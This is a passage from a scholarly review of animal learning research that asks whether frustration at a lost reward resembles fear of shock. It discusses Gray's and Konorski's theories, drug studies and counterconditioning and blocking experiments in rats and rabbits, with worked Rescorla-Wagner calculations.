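More empty cups made the rats more persistent, but more of the stronger shocks made them less persistent. With the weaker shock (150 volts), three trials a day made them most persistent. To explain this, Linden argues that the rats had learned to keep running while afraid, and that this learning carried over to extinction to the extent that their fear resembled frustration. On this account, three of the weaker shocks a day produced the fear most like frustration, while stronger or more frequent shocks produced fear too intense to resemble it.

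Animals often respond to a stimulus that only resembles the one used in training. A dog trained to salivate to one musical note will salivate somewhat to a note close in pitch, even though the notes are different. Fear and frustration could likewise be similar but distinct states. However, Linden's results would look much the same if fear and frustration were a single state that varies in strength, because mild fear would then match frustration better than intense fear does.

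Complete transfer would favour a single state, but Linden did not find it. With three bad trials a day, even the more effective of the two shocks produced less persistence than the empty cup, though a shock of another strength might have matched it. Incomplete transfer does not prove that there are two states either. In extinction the rats found an empty cup, which the shocked rats had never seen in training, and this difference alone could have made them give up sooner.

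The rats may also have learned to persist through disruption in general. In 1972, Amsel extended his theory to any event that disrupts behaviour, proposing that an animal that learns to carry on through one disruption will carry on through others. The theory correctly predicts the result of an earlier experiment by Linden, in which a 125-volt shock too weak to slow the rats during training did not make them persist in extinction. The effect of missing food is harder to explain, because it did not measurably slow the rats during training in the 1976 experiment, yet it made them the most persistent of all. Capaldi's theory also has trouble explaining the results for the shocked rats, since it predicts that those given the most shocks would persist longest, and they did not.

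Persistence can carry over between very different situations. Green and colleagues report that rats given irregular rewards later persisted in a different apparatus, with a different response and while they wanted something different. Rats that had fully recovered from a switch to weaker sucrose no longer reacted to a smaller reward in a runway. Learning to avoid shock also affects the later reaction to weaker sucrose. In such cases the two situations share few sights or movements, so an internal state could plausibly link them. The results do not show whether that state is an emotion or a general tolerance of setbacks.

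### Pain, temperament and aggression

Restraint and pain both strengthen a rat's reaction to weaker sucrose. This would happen if each event added to a single state, but it could also happen if the events produced separate states whose effects add up, just as heat and a heavy pack are different burdens that both slow a hiker down.

Losing a reward also affects pain, but it makes the pain milder. After a switch to weaker sucrose, rats are less sensitive to a hot plate or to pressure on their skin. Green and colleagues suspect that the brain's opioids are responsible, partly because rats cut their drinking less after a reward loss if they are in a place where they previously had morphine. If pain and reward loss were simply amounts of one thing, it would be odd for pain to make the loss worse while the loss eases pain. This is less of a problem for Gray, whose hypothesis concerned the fear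 of pain. Fear can also dull pain, so this may be another resemblance between fear and frustration.

Breeding provides stronger evidence for a shared cause. Since the 1960s, breeders have selected one strain of Roman rats for quickly learning to avoid shock by running between two compartments, and another for learning this slowly. Neither strain was selected for how it reacts to missing food, but the slow learners show a larger partial reinforcement extinction effect and react more strongly to reduced rewards, both in runways and when drinking sucrose. Their slow learning may reflect anxiety, because the task requires a rat to run back into a compartment where it has been shocked, and a more anxious rat may hesitate to do so. Selection for one trait can change others by chance, but a shared sensitivity to threat and loss is a natural explanation.

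In people, it is less clear who should be most easily frustrated. Gray's theory implies that people who are sensitive to punishment should be. Corr disagreed in an earlier paper, *J. A. Gray's reinforcement sensitivity theory and frustrative nonreward*. He argued that frustration depends on expecting a reward, so people who are sensitive to reward, such as impulsive people, should feel it most. He thought anxiety might then make it worse. His argument was theoretical, and both views could be partly true, because a person has to expect a reward before losing it and may then react more or less strongly to the loss.

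Evidence from mice fits Gray's hypothesis less well. In one experiment, mice that had unexpectedly lost rewards moved around more and were more aggressive towards an intruder. They showed no increase in anxiety-like or depression-like behaviour, and they were as sociable as before. If frustration and fear were one state called anxiety, anxiety-like behaviour should have increased somewhat. Green and colleagues know of no other study that has tested reward loss on all of these measures. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how mice would do on the same tests after mild, irregular shocks. The shocks might make mice fearful only in the place where they received them, and frustration could likewise be limited to the place where the mice lost rewards.

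### Anti-anxiety drugs

Gray's own evidence came mainly from the effects of drugs. In *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, McNaughton (2011), a former student and long-time collaborator of Gray, recalls that the hypothesis at first rested on a single barbiturate, amobarbital, and a handful of behaviours. The pattern has held up well since. Rats on anti-anxiety drugs press a lever for regular food as usual, and they still escape from shock. But they are worse at holding back from an action that brings shock, and they keep responding for longer when food stops coming (extinction). The drugs therefore make both shock and missing food less effective at stopping behaviour, while leaving much other behaviour unchanged.

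Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, has nearly the same pattern of effects. McNaughton reports that every effective anti-anxiety drug tested so far also slows the theta rhythm, a regular electrical wave in the rat's hippocampus, and that drugs without an effect on anxiety do not. The drugs that slow it include buspirone, which is newer than the barbiturates and works differently. Corr and McNaughton (2012) write in *Neuroscience and Approach/Avoidance Personality Traits* that buspirone shares no side effects with the older drugs. Drowsiness is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

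The evidence from weaker sucrose is more complicated. Chlordiazepoxide, a sedative in the same family as Valium, doesn't affect how much rats drink in the first session after the switch, but it makes them drink more in the second. Alcohol and two other sedatives have the same delayed effect. To find out whether the drug works only after a night's rest or just requires some experience of the weaker solution, experimenters extended the first session from five minutes to twenty. Chlordiazepoxide still had no effect in the first five minutes, but it increased drinking in the next five.

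The drug thus seems not to affect the rat's immediate reaction to the loss. This is compatible with Gray's hypothesis, which was about anticipation. In Amsel's terms, the first taste of weak sucrose produces primary frustration, and the rat begins to anticipate further frustration only after some experience. Similarly, anti-anxiety drugs do not stop a rat from escaping a shock that has already begun. In both cases the drugs act on what the animal has learned to expect and seem to have little effect on its reaction to the event itself.

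Chlordiazepoxide also abolishes the partial reinforcement extinction effect in runways. Amsel's account would explain this because a rat that feels little frustration in training cannot learn that frustration leads to food. But the drug also interferes with memory. Rats given it just after their first session with weaker sucrose later reacted more strongly to the loss, apparently because they had not properly stored the memory that the solution had become worse. Capaldi's account, in which the effect depends on remembering unrewarded trials, would therefore also predict that the drug abolishes it. The drug's effect on persistence does not show whether emotion or memory causes that persistence.

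Rats may drink alcohol to relieve their frustration. In one experiment, rats drank more alcohol just after a session with weaker sucrose, and then explored more in a test where exploration is a sign of low anxiety. Green and colleagues also mention the possibility that frustrated animals look for stimulation. Rats that recovered quickly from the loss worked harder for alcohol than rats that recovered slowly, even though the slower rats should have needed it more if they were seeking relief.

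Even a perfect match in drug effects would not prove that fear and frustration are the same. Aspirin relieves a headache and lowers a fever, but these are different conditions. A drug can act on a step that two states share, such as the one that stops behaviour, even if everything before that step differs. Gray's 1982 theory also had a problem with circularity, because he used the reactions that the drugs reduce to decide which events activate the behavioural inhibition system. Corr says that this came close to a tautology, since drug effects could then hardly count as evidence for the system. The newer drugs helped because they had the same effects and Gray had not used them to define the system.

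### From fear to conflict

In 2000, Gray and McNaughton revised the theory, proposing that the behavioural inhibition system responds to conflict between goals rather than detecting signals of shock and missing food. They also separated fear from anxiety. In the new version, fear moves an animal away from danger, for example by flight, while anxiety lets it approach danger cautiously when it has a reason to go there.

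Robert and Caroline Blanchard had found evidence for such a division by introducing a cat to rats living in an artificial burrow. The rats behaved differently when the cat was there than when it only might be there. Anti-anxiety drugs changed their behaviour only when the cat might be there.

If anti-anxiety drugs leave fear alone, the fact that they reduce frustration cannot show that frustration is fear. This removes much of the original support for equating the two. The drugs may instead reduce conflict. A rat that has been shocked at a food cup still wants the food, and a hungry rat given weak sucrose still wants the sugar, so both have a reason to approach and a reason to stay away. This would also explain why the drugs help rats to avoid shock by running between two compartments, a task in which they have to approach the place they fear.

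According to Corr and McNaughton, the system becomes active when both tendencies are strong and roughly balanced. When one is much stronger, it prevails, and anti-anxiety drugs make no difference. A punisher can therefore reduce an animal's behaviour without causing anxiety, and a lost reward should be able to do the same. The sated rats that drink weak sucrose without signs of disappointment fit this account, because they have little reason to approach the sugar and therefore little conflict.

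Neo tested whether people have a separate conflict system. Volunteers working for pay could press a key that won them 10 cents half of the time and otherwise lost them nothing, 10 cents or 20 cents, depending on the condition. Another key had no effect on their money. Recordings of the volunteers' brain activity showed that theta waves were strongest, at some sites, when the possible gain and loss were equal. A system that only tracked losses would have responded most to the 20-cent loss. The experiment used money that people could lose and did not test whether a missing reward creates the same conflict.

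In the revised theory, Corr and McNaughton separate the stage that values an event from the later stage that produces approach or avoidance. A missed gain and an actual loss both lead to avoidance, but the first stage values gains and losses separately. People typically accept a gamble only if they could win about twice as much as they could lose. In a related experiment, people moved a computer mouse either to win money or to avoid losing it, and the amount affected their speed more when it was a possible loss. A missed dollar and a lost dollar could therefore lead to the same kind of avoidance, but at different strengths. This comparison is easy with money because both amounts are in dollars, but nobody knows how many missing food pellets are as bad for a rat as one shock.

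## Do animals have one scale of value or two opposed motivational systems?

If animals placed every event on a single scale, with food above zero and shock below it, we could say how many missing pellets are as bad as one shock. In his 1967 book *Integrative Activity of the Brain*, the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski instead proposed that the brain has one motivational system for rewards and another for punishers, and that each inhibits the other. If he was right, losing a reward could act like a punisher by making the reward system less active, so that it inhibits the punisher system less.

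### Chewing, blinking, approaching and withdrawing

Konorski divided learned responses into two kinds. Consummatory responses are specific to one outcome. A rabbit chews when it hears a signal for water in its mouth, and blinks when it hears a signal for a shock near its eye. Preparatory responses are the same for a class of outcomes. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* gives as examples approaching a signal for food or water and withdrawing from a signal for shock.

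On this theory, according to *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2022), an animal links a signal both to the sensory properties of the outcome, such as the feel of water in the mouth, and to its value, which water shares with other rewards. The links to value activate Konorski's two systems.

Approach and withdrawal are awkward to measure because they depend on what the surroundings allow. Krank (1982), in *Motivational Interactions*, explains that experimenters can measure chewing or blinking instead, since Konorski thought these specific responses also depend on the underlying motivational state. Some evidence for this is that a rabbit's thirst and the amount of water it gets both affect how well it learns to move its jaw at a signal for water.

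### Why a signal for lost food should act like a signal for shock

Anthony Dickinson and M. F. Dearing developed Konorski's proposal in a 1979 chapter. Its main prediction follows from simple arithmetic, which Krank sets out by combining the proposal with the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Each signal has a reward value and a punisher value, and each system subtracts the other's value from its own:

appetitive total = reward value − punisher value

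aversive total = punisher value − reward value

An excitor has a value of 1 in its own system, and an inhibitor has a value of −1. If food and shock are equally strong, the totals are as follows.

| Signal for | Reward value | Punisher value | Appetitive total | Aversive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| No shock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| No food | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

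A signal for no food has the same totals as a signal for shock, because subtracting −1 from the aversive side adds 1 to it. A signal for no shock likewise matches a signal for food. An animal should therefore treat the two signals in each pair alike, even though it learned about them from different events.

Animals tend to avoid a signal for no food and approach a signal for no shock. But Krank points out that experimenters always test this in a place where the animal expects the food or the shock. A pigeon that moves away from a signal for no food may be heading for a part of the box where food seems more likely, and a rat that approaches a safety signal may be leaving a part that frightens it.

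### A cue for both food and shock

If a cue predicts both food worth +5 and a shock worth −5, the two cancel out on a single scale, and the cue is worth 0, the same as a cue that predicts nothing. An animal guided only by this number would treat the two cues alike. That seems wrong, because a hungry rat at a cup where it has been both fed and shocked is in the kind of conflict that the revised version of Gray's theory links to anxiety.

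Having two systems does not automatically solve the problem. In Krank's equations, both totals for this cue are also 5 − 5 = 0. The aversive total is always the appetitive total with its sign reversed, so two systems that suppress each other completely guide behaviour just as a single scale would. The animal can feel conflicted only if the suppression is partial. If each system subtracts only half of the other's value, both totals for this cue are 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, while both totals for a cue that predicts nothing are 0.

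Partial suppression also weakens the equivalence between lost food and shock, and the more conflict the theory allows, the weaker the equivalence becomes. With the same halving, a signal for no food has an aversive total of 0.5, compared with 1 for a signal for shock.

Theta waves in Neo's volunteers were strongest, at some sites, when a key press could win or lose the same amount. Conflict between two partly independent systems would explain this, but so would a single scale, on which that choice would be the hardest because pressing was worth about as much as not pressing. A better test would compare a gain and loss of ten cents with a gain and loss of ten dollars. On a single scale, both pairs cancel out. Two systems should produce more conflict when the stakes are higher, although the larger gamble is also riskier.

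### Why rabbits

Experimenters can use counterconditioning, which pairs a signal with one kind of event and then with the opposite kind, to test whether the two systems inhibit each other. The results are often ambiguous in rats, because a rat that freezes at a signal for shock cannot walk to the food cup, even if its appetite is unaffected.

Experiments with rabbits avoid this problem because they can measure two responses that use different muscles, so a rabbit can make both at once. Water squirted through a tube in the cheek makes a thirsty rabbit move its jaw, and a shock near the eye makes it close its eyelid and its nictitating membrane, a third eyelid. If a tone regularly comes before the water or the shock, the rabbit starts to make the matching response during the tone.

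In 1974 Michael Scavio trained rabbits with a tone and shock, and then with the same tone and water. They were slow to learn the jaw movement. To check that the eye response was not interfering with the jaw movement, he tested whether the two were statistically independent. If neither response affects the other, a rabbit that moves its jaw on 50% of trials and closes its eye membrane on 40% should do both on about 20%. The responses were independent by this test. But Krank notes a problem with the test, since two systems that inhibit each other in the brain should also make the responses rarely coincide.

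Krank's own results provide a better argument. Five rabbits heard a one-second tone followed by a shock, 20 times a day for ten days, and by the end they closed the eyelid on at least 90% of trials. Krank then followed the tone with water instead, on the same schedule. These rabbits learned the jaw movement much more slowly than five rabbits that had not been exposed to the tone or the shock before, and they never caught up. Yet they had almost stopped closing the eyelid within two or three days of the change to water, so eyelid closure cannot have interfered with the jaw movement after that.

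In another experiment, Krank ruled out the possibility that the rabbits learned slowly because they had stopped paying attention to the tone. A light alone led to water, but the light and tone together did not. The tone that had signalled shock suppressed jaw movements to the light from the start of this training, which would not have happened if the rabbits were ignoring it. A signal for shock thus passes both of the usual tests for an inhibitor of responses to water.

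Shock also weakens an animal's established response to a signal for reward. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* reports that Lovibond and Dickinson found this in rabbits in 1982, when they paired such a signal with a mild shock near the eye. Bromage and Scavio (1978), in *Effects of an aversive CS+ and CS− under deprivation*, found that a signal for shock suppressed new learning about water even in very thirsty rabbits.

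### Rewards do not slow learning about shock

If the inhibition is mutual, a signal for reward should be slow to become a signal for shock. The first evidence came from one dog, which Konorski and Szwejkowska tested in 1956. They sounded a metronome that had previously signalled food, then shocked the dog's leg, and the dog did not learn to lift its leg reliably. But they gave only one shock trial per session, among trials with other food signals, and the dog did learn once shock trials became more frequent.

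Scavio and Gormezano (1980), in *Classical-classical transfer*, tested the prediction in rabbits and found the opposite. When a tone came before shock, rabbits that had already learned that the tone signalled water learned the membrane response faster than rabbits that had received the tone and the water separately. The 2022 paper cites this experiment as evidence for mutual inhibition, but Scavio and Gormezano concluded that the interaction is asymmetrical.

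Familiarity explains part of the result. Animals are slow to learn about a stimulus that has often had no consequence, and a tone that has led to water keeps their attention better than one that has led to nothing. Dickinson (1976) made the comparison that shows this in *Appetitive-aversion interactions*. Rats pressed a lever for food in eight sessions. One group also heard a 30-second tone 20 times a session and got free pellets during it. Two other groups heard the same tones, but one got the free pellets at random and the other got them only when the tone was off. A fourth group got free pellets and no tones. Dickinson then ended four tones with a shock and, like Kamin, measured fear by the drop in pressing.

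On the second shock trial, the rats that had never heard the tone before were the most afraid, those that had heard it without a reliable link to food were the least afraid, and those for which it had signalled food were in between. A second experiment with 32 rats confirmed that a tone paired with food became a shock signal faster than a tone that was merely familiar. This held even when the rats continued to get free food while learning about the shock, so the first result was not due only to the food signal losing its meaning.

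These findings do not rule out that reward inhibits fear somewhat, because the benefit of keeping the rat's attention could hide this effect. But attempts to find it by this method have had little success. In the 2001 thesis *Appetitive-to-aversive CS-counterconditioning, positive transfer of excitatory conditioning*, animals learned exactly when food would follow a signal, and then got a shock after the signal instead. In three experiments with different delays, the earlier food training either helped the animals learn about the shock or had no effect.

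Tait, Quesnel and Ten Have (1986), in *Classical-classical transfer*, went further and made a single tone produce both responses. They paired a tone with water 25 times a day for ten days in eight rabbits, then paired the water with shock 25 times a day for seven days. The tone never came before a shock. When they played the tone alone, the rabbits moved their jaws and closed their membranes. Rabbits that had missed either stage rarely closed the membrane. Apparently the tone reminded the rabbits of the water, which reminded them of the shock.

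Two systems that suppressed each other completely could not both have been active enough to produce these responses. Two systems that suppressed each other partially could have been, and there was a hint of suppression in the second stage. Rabbits that had learned to expect water after the tone closed their membranes in response to the water on 64% of trials, compared with 86% for rabbits that had received the tone and water separately. Tait and colleagues could not tell whether this difference came from motivation or from a backward association between the water and the tone.

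### The eye response and the unpleasantness of shock

A rabbit can close its eye because it expects a shock, regardless of how unpleasant the shock now seems. Experiments that measure the unpleasantness itself give more support to mutual inhibition. Tait and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Dearing and Dickinson in which shock became a less effective punisher after it had been paired with water. Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a shock that came before food, may have undergone a similar change. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* reports that food signals also affect fear of other signals. If the expected food offsets the expected shock, the shock is more surprising and should produce more learning.

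The asymmetry between water and shock may therefore come partly from what the experimenters measured. Tait and colleagues suggest that an animal uses a signal to predict which event is coming, that the signal also affects the animal's motivation, and that the predictive effect can hide the motivational one. This fits Konorski's division. Learning that a tone signals water could make the tone a better cue for closing the eye but a less unpleasant warning of shock.

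In *Concurrent development of excitatory and inhibitory associations during backward conditioning*, Tait and Saladin (1986) played rabbits a tone just after a shock instead of before it. When they later used the tone to punish the rabbits for licking, the rabbits licked less, as they would for a signal of something unpleasant. But the same rabbits were slow to learn to close their nictitating membrane (third eyelid) when the tone came before a shock, as if the tone had become a signal for safety. On a single scale of value, the tone could not be both above and below zero. This is strong evidence that animals store more than one value for each signal, but one value might belong to an expected event and the other to an emotion, which would not require separate systems for reward and punishment.

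### Does shock undo a food signal better than omission does?

Whether animals have one scale of value or two opposed systems, shock should suppress a response to a food signal faster than leaving out the food does. The table shows a signal that starts with a reward value of 1, assuming a learning rate of 0.5 and a shock as bad as the food is good. The last two columns also assume that each system corrects only its own error.

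| Trial | Food omitted: value | Shock instead of food: value on one scale | Shock instead of food: reward value | Shock instead of food: punisher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

On both accounts, one shock reduces the signal's net value to zero, whereas one omission only halves it. The two accounts also predict the same net value on every later trial, so the speed of learning cannot distinguish them. However, a single scale keeps no trace of the food, while a separate reward system keeps as much of its learning as it would in ordinary extinction. With two systems, the response to food should therefore return if something removed the fear.

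The mice licked less after a tone for shock than after a tone for missing reward, but the shock also punished licking directly, so this result does not settle whether animals have one scale of value or two opposed systems. Jeffs and Duka avoided this problem in *Single-response appetitive Pavlovian to instrumental transfer is supressed by aversive counter-conditioning*, which tested 36 students. The students learned that one image always came with a win of 50 pence. They then saw the image twelve times without money, beside unpleasant photographs in one group and neutral ones in the other. Later they pressed a button to win money. The image still made the group that had seen neutral photographs press more vigorously, but it no longer did so for the group that had seen unpleasant ones.

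The unpleasant photographs evidently had an effect that twelve showings without money had not. They reduced how vigorously people pressed when they saw the image, but had no detectable effect on whether people started to press. The comparison with omission is imperfect, though, because the experimenter described the photographs as a different task and the students had little reason to expect money during it.

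Whether the effect of counterconditioning lasts depends on the measure. Jeffs and Duka describe an experiment in which people learned in a brightly lit room that a signal predicted a reward, then had unpleasant counterconditioning in a dim one. Back in the bright room, they expected the reward again, but their liking for the signal did not return. The expectation had survived, as it often does after extinction. This fits well with Konorski's distinction between what an outcome is and what it is worth.

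Fear also returns after counterconditioning with food. Brooks, Hale and colleagues (1995), in *Reinstatement after counterconditioning*, paired a signal with shock and then with food until rats responded to it as a food signal. When the rats then received shocks without any signal, their fear of the original signal returned and replaced the response to food. This happened only if the signal had originally been paired with shock and the new shocks were given in the place where the rats were tested. Brooks and colleagues note that fear returns in the same way after extinction, so replacing the shock with food does not erase the fear any more than leaving the shock out does.

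The opposite change may be more durable. After training rabbits with both water and shock, Scavio and Gormezano trained them with each again. The rabbits relearned the membrane response much faster than they had first learned it, but this was not true of the jaw movement. Jeffs and Duka report that several studies in people also found larger effects when reversing a signal for something pleasant than when reversing a signal for something unpleasant. Shock may have erased what the rabbits had learned about water. Alternatively, the learning may have survived while fear of the tone kept suppressing it, which would look the same until the fear had gone.

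Such questions matter for addiction because drug-related signals can trigger a relapse long after a person has stopped using drugs. But few experiments have used punishers to undo reward signals, according to *Aversive Counterconditioning Attenuates Reward Signaling in the Ventral Striatum*. An early report described low relapse over two years among addicted people who received shocks while reliving past drug use, but it was not an experiment.

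### Is it just arousal?

Rewards and punishers both excite the animal, a shared effect that neither a single scale of value nor two opposed systems includes. In *Unravelling the neurocognitive mechanisms underlying counterconditioning in humans*, people's pupils widened and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose when they expected either a reward or a threat. Such measures alone cannot show whether someone dreads what follows a signal or looks forward to it. A cue that predicts both food and shock would also raise arousal, since two exciting events do not cancel each other out.

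Arousal complicates Krank's test of whether a signal for no shock acts like a signal for water. Besides the two groups already described, five rabbits heard the tone immediately after each shock, when no further shock was due for a while. A separate experiment had shown that this training made the tone inhibit the eyelid response. Another five rabbits got the tone and the shock at unrelated times. When the tone later signalled water, the rabbits that had heard it after each shock at first learned the jaw movement faster than rabbits that had never been shocked, as the two-system theory predicts. But the rabbits that had received the tone and the shock at unrelated times did equally well.

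The tone cannot have helped the second of these groups by signalling safety, because it signalled nothing. Krank suggests that shock may have made both groups more excitable and so more likely to move their jaws at any sound. Even before any water training, rabbits moved their jaws on 30 to 40% of trials when they heard a tone that had come either before shock or at random times relative to it. These jaw movements are a serious problem for experiments in which earlier shock seems to increase responses to water. They do not undermine the finding that a signal for shock reduces those responses, since extra movements would have made a reduction harder to detect.

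Arousal does not explain why, after training in which the tone and a light together led to water, neither group responded more to the tone alone than rabbits without earlier shocks did. Krank also considered that the rabbits might have come to fear the conditioning box. This fear would lower their expectation of water, so the water would surprise them more and they would learn more from it. But this cannot explain why both groups at first also moved their jaws more than unshocked rabbits on trials that never led to water. Krank thought some combination of arousal, fear of the box and changes in attention was likely.

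Krank revised the theory so that the inhibition runs in one direction and stops at zero. A signal for shock with a value of 1 still subtracts 1 from the appetitive total. A safety signal with a value of −1 can cancel existing fear, but once no fear is left it has no further effect, whereas in the original theory it would have added 1 to the appetitive total. Under the revision, fear and appetite still oppose each other, but a signal for no shock is no longer equivalent to a signal for reward.

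The case for this revision depends on whether the safety tone really signaled safety. Krank checked that it inhibited the eyelid response, but Tait and Saladin later found that a tone played after shock can be slow to start triggering that response and still be unpleasant enough to punish licking. If Krank's tone was unpleasant too, we wouldn't expect it to help the rabbits learn about water, and the original theory could still be right.

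Krank also tested only how shock training affects learning about water. If a missing reward is equivalent to a punisher, training with water should also affect learning about shock, because a signal for no water should act like a signal for shock. Scavio and Gormezano's rabbits that got the tone and water separately may have learned that the tone signaled no water. The theory predicts that these rabbits would learn about shock faster, but they learned more slowly. However, they would also have learned slowly if they had stopped paying attention to the tone. Blocking experiments are less open to this problem because they measure what the animal learns about a new signal.

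## Can a signal for no food take the place of a signal for shock?

In Krank's equations, a signal for no food has the same totals as a signal for shock. If only those totals guide learning, either signal should make a shock less surprising. A rat that is shocked after a signal for no food and a new light appear together should therefore learn little about the light, just as Kamin's rats learned nothing about a light when a noise already predicted the shock. This prediction is odd because the signal for no food has never come before a shock.

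### Blocking when the outcome changes

Transreinforcer blocking, in which the two signals have different outcomes, is easier to accept when both outcomes are unpleasant. *Affective Valence Regulates Associative Competition in Pavlovian Conditioning* describes a 1974 experiment in which Bakal, Johnson and Rescorla first paired a signal with foot shock. They then presented that signal together with a new one, followed by a klaxon, a horn loud enough to startle. The shock signal blocked learning about the new signal, although shock and the klaxon have little in common except that animals dislike both.

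Ganesan and Pearce found the same with rewards in 1988. Their rats were hungry and thirsty, and learned that a signal predicted water. When that signal and a new one then came before food, the rats learned less than usual about the new signal and approached the food site less often when it came on. Blocking also occurred when the rats were trained with food first and water second. But in 1997 Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller reported that changing the outcome disrupted blocking.

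A rat can easily tell food from water, so it should notice that the outcome has changed. In *Learning about qualitatively different outcomes during a blocking procedure*, Rescorla (1999) studied what rats learn in such cases, using food pellets and sugar water, which rats value about equally but do not confuse. In two experiments, he showed that when a light already predicted one of these foods, it blocked learning about a sound presented with the light, as measured by visits to the food cup. This happened whether the food stayed the same or changed.

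In a third experiment, sixteen rats learned to earn pellets and sugar water, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. They then learned that one light predicted pellets and another predicted sugar water. Rescorla added a different sound to each light and followed both combinations with the same food. One sound therefore came with the food its light already predicted, while the other came with a different food from the one its light predicted.

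When the sounds came on alone, the rats visited the cup 8.1 times a minute during the sound that came with the unchanged food and 6.9 times a minute during the sound that came with a change of food. The difference was not statistically significant, and both rates were only a little above the 4.3 visits a minute that the rats made in silence. But a signal for a particular food also makes rats work harder at whatever response has earned that food. In the tests with the lever and the chain, only the sound that came with a change of food had this effect. The rats had therefore learned which food followed that sound, even though it hardly increased their visits to the cup.

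Rescorla explained this with Konorski's distinction between an outcome's value and its sensory properties. Pellets and sugar water are both good, so a light that predicts one already predicts the value of the other. The rat has nothing to learn about value, but it does learn about the new taste and texture. Betts, Brandon and Wagner had found evidence for the same division in rabbits, using eyeblinks to measure the specific response and startle to measure fear. Rescorla also considered that the rats might learn about the new food as a whole but then expect too much, and that the resulting frustration might suppress their visits to the cup. His data did not show which explanation was correct.

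If the first explanation is correct, transreinforcer blocking is well suited to comparing a missing reward with a punisher, because it can show whether the two are alike in value even though a rat can tell an empty cup from a shock.

### How large should the effect be?

Suppose that, on a signed scale, a shock has a value of −1 and a well-trained signal for no food has a value of −0.8. When this signal appears with a new one that has a value of 0, the total prediction is −0.8. If a shock follows, the error is −1 − (−0.8) = −0.2, which leaves little to learn. If the new signal were instead paired with a neutral signal, the error would be −1, and if it were paired with a signal for food with a value of 0.8, the error would be −1.8.

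The table uses an assumed learning rate of 0.5 for each signal, so together the two signals correct the whole error in one trial, each contributing half of the change.

| Companion of the new signal | Total prediction | Error when the shock comes | New signal's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal for no food | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Neutral stimulus | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Signal for food | 0.8 | −1.8 | −0.9 |

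The bottom row is an example of superconditioning, in which a new signal gains more strength than usual because the signal presented with it predicted the opposite of what happened. Superconditioning and blocking follow from the same subtraction, so evidence for one is also some evidence for the other.

Two opposed systems give the same numbers. The signal for no food has a reward value of −0.8 and a punisher value of 0. Subtracting the reward value from the punisher value gives an aversive total of 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8. If the aversive system counts a shock as 1, its error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If a signal for no food blocks learning about shock, that would therefore support the idea that lost food and shock are both opposed to reward, but it would not show whether animals have one scale of value or two systems.

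Blocking should be weaker if suppression is only partial. If each system subtracts only half of the other's value, the aversive total is 0.4 and the error is 0.6. An experimenter could use the amount of blocking to estimate how strongly the systems oppose each other, but would first need to know how much food is equivalent to one shock.

### Signals for shock and safety in a maze

The clearest early evidence was about how shock training affects learning about food. In *Pavlovian aversive to instrumental appetitive transfer*, Fowler, Goodman and Zanich (1977) trained 96 rats with a burst of white noise and a shock. For some rats, the shock came two seconds after the noise. For others, the noise and the shock always came on separate trials, so the noise signalled safety. A control group had equal numbers of both kinds of trial.

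The hungry rats then learned to choose between the arms of a T-shaped maze, one with a bright end wall and the other with a dim one. The noise sounded whenever a rat ran into the correct arm. Depending on the group, the rat found zero, one, two or four pellets there.

Among the rats that found food, those that heard the shock noise in the correct arm made fewer errors than the control group, and those that heard the safety noise there made more. A signal for shock should punish the correct choice, and the shock noise did slow the rats down in that arm at first. The difference in errors makes sense if the rats learned from surprise. Food is a bigger improvement on the shock that one noise predicts than on the safety that the other predicts, so the rats that heard the shock noise would learn more about the brightness of the wall.

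The shock noise made no difference to the errors of rats that found no pellets. It should have affected them too if it simply made rats more alert. Among rats that found pellets, its effect was about the same whether they found one, two or four. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this because a larger reward raises the prediction error by the same amount in every group, so the differences between groups stay the same.

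Fowler and his colleagues had earlier favoured an explanation that did not involve value. They thought a rat might remember only whether the noise meant something was coming, and then apply this to food. A signal for shock would help because it came to mean "food is coming", and a signal for safety would interfere because it meant "nothing is coming". Zanich and Fowler tested this in 1978 with signals for food and no food in the same kind of maze task. *Blocking and enhancement of fear conditioning by appetitive CSs* (Goodman and Fowler, 1983) reports that a signal for food after the correct choice slowed learning, while a signal for no food speeded it up. If the rats had remembered only whether something was coming, the signal for food should have helped.

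### A signal for no food before a shock

In 1977, Anthony Dickinson tested whether a signal for no food blocks fear learning, and according to Goodman and Fowler he found no evidence that it did. But in their 1979 chapter, Dickinson and Dearing reported that it reduced fear learning. A new signal became less frightening when it was presented with a signal for no food than when it was presented with a signal that had occurred at random times relative to food.

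Goodman and Fowler suspected that the shocks in the 1977 experiment had been too weak and tried again with three groups of eight rats. In one group, a light always came on five seconds before some pellets. In another, the light and the pellets always came at different times. The experimenters noticed that these rats often reared up or moved away from the food cup when the light came on. The third group got the pellets without any light.

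The rats then moved to a different box, where they could drink from a tube. Once a day, a clicker sounded for 20 seconds, the light came on for the last five, and a shock followed. Goodman and Fowler measured fear of the clicker by how much the rats' licking fell before the light came on.

With a shock of 0.5 milliamps, the signal for no food had no reliable effect. In a repeat of the experiment with new rats and a shock of 1 milliamp, all three groups learned to fear the clicker equally quickly and differed only after the shocks stopped. Over 30 daily trials of extinction, the rats with the signal for no food lost their fear of the clicker faster. On Kamin's scale, where .50 means no fear and .00 means the animal stops responding completely, they averaged .27, compared with .21 for the group that had never seen the light before and .16 for the group with the signal for food.

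Goodman and Fowler concluded that the rats with the signal for no food had learned less fear. They argued that extinction is a more sensitive measure than training, because during training fear suppresses licking so quickly that differences are hard to see. But the light also came on during extinction, so it may have changed how fast the rats lost their fear rather than how much they had learned. If a signal for no food leads a rat to expect something bad, the absence of the shock is a bigger surprise and extinction should be faster. By that time, however, the light had come before several shocks, and rats in all three groups drank very little while it was on.

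Either reading supports some equivalence between lost food and shock, but the effect is much smaller than the near-complete blocking in the table. The value of −0.8 may have been too negative for a signal that four pellets would be missing.

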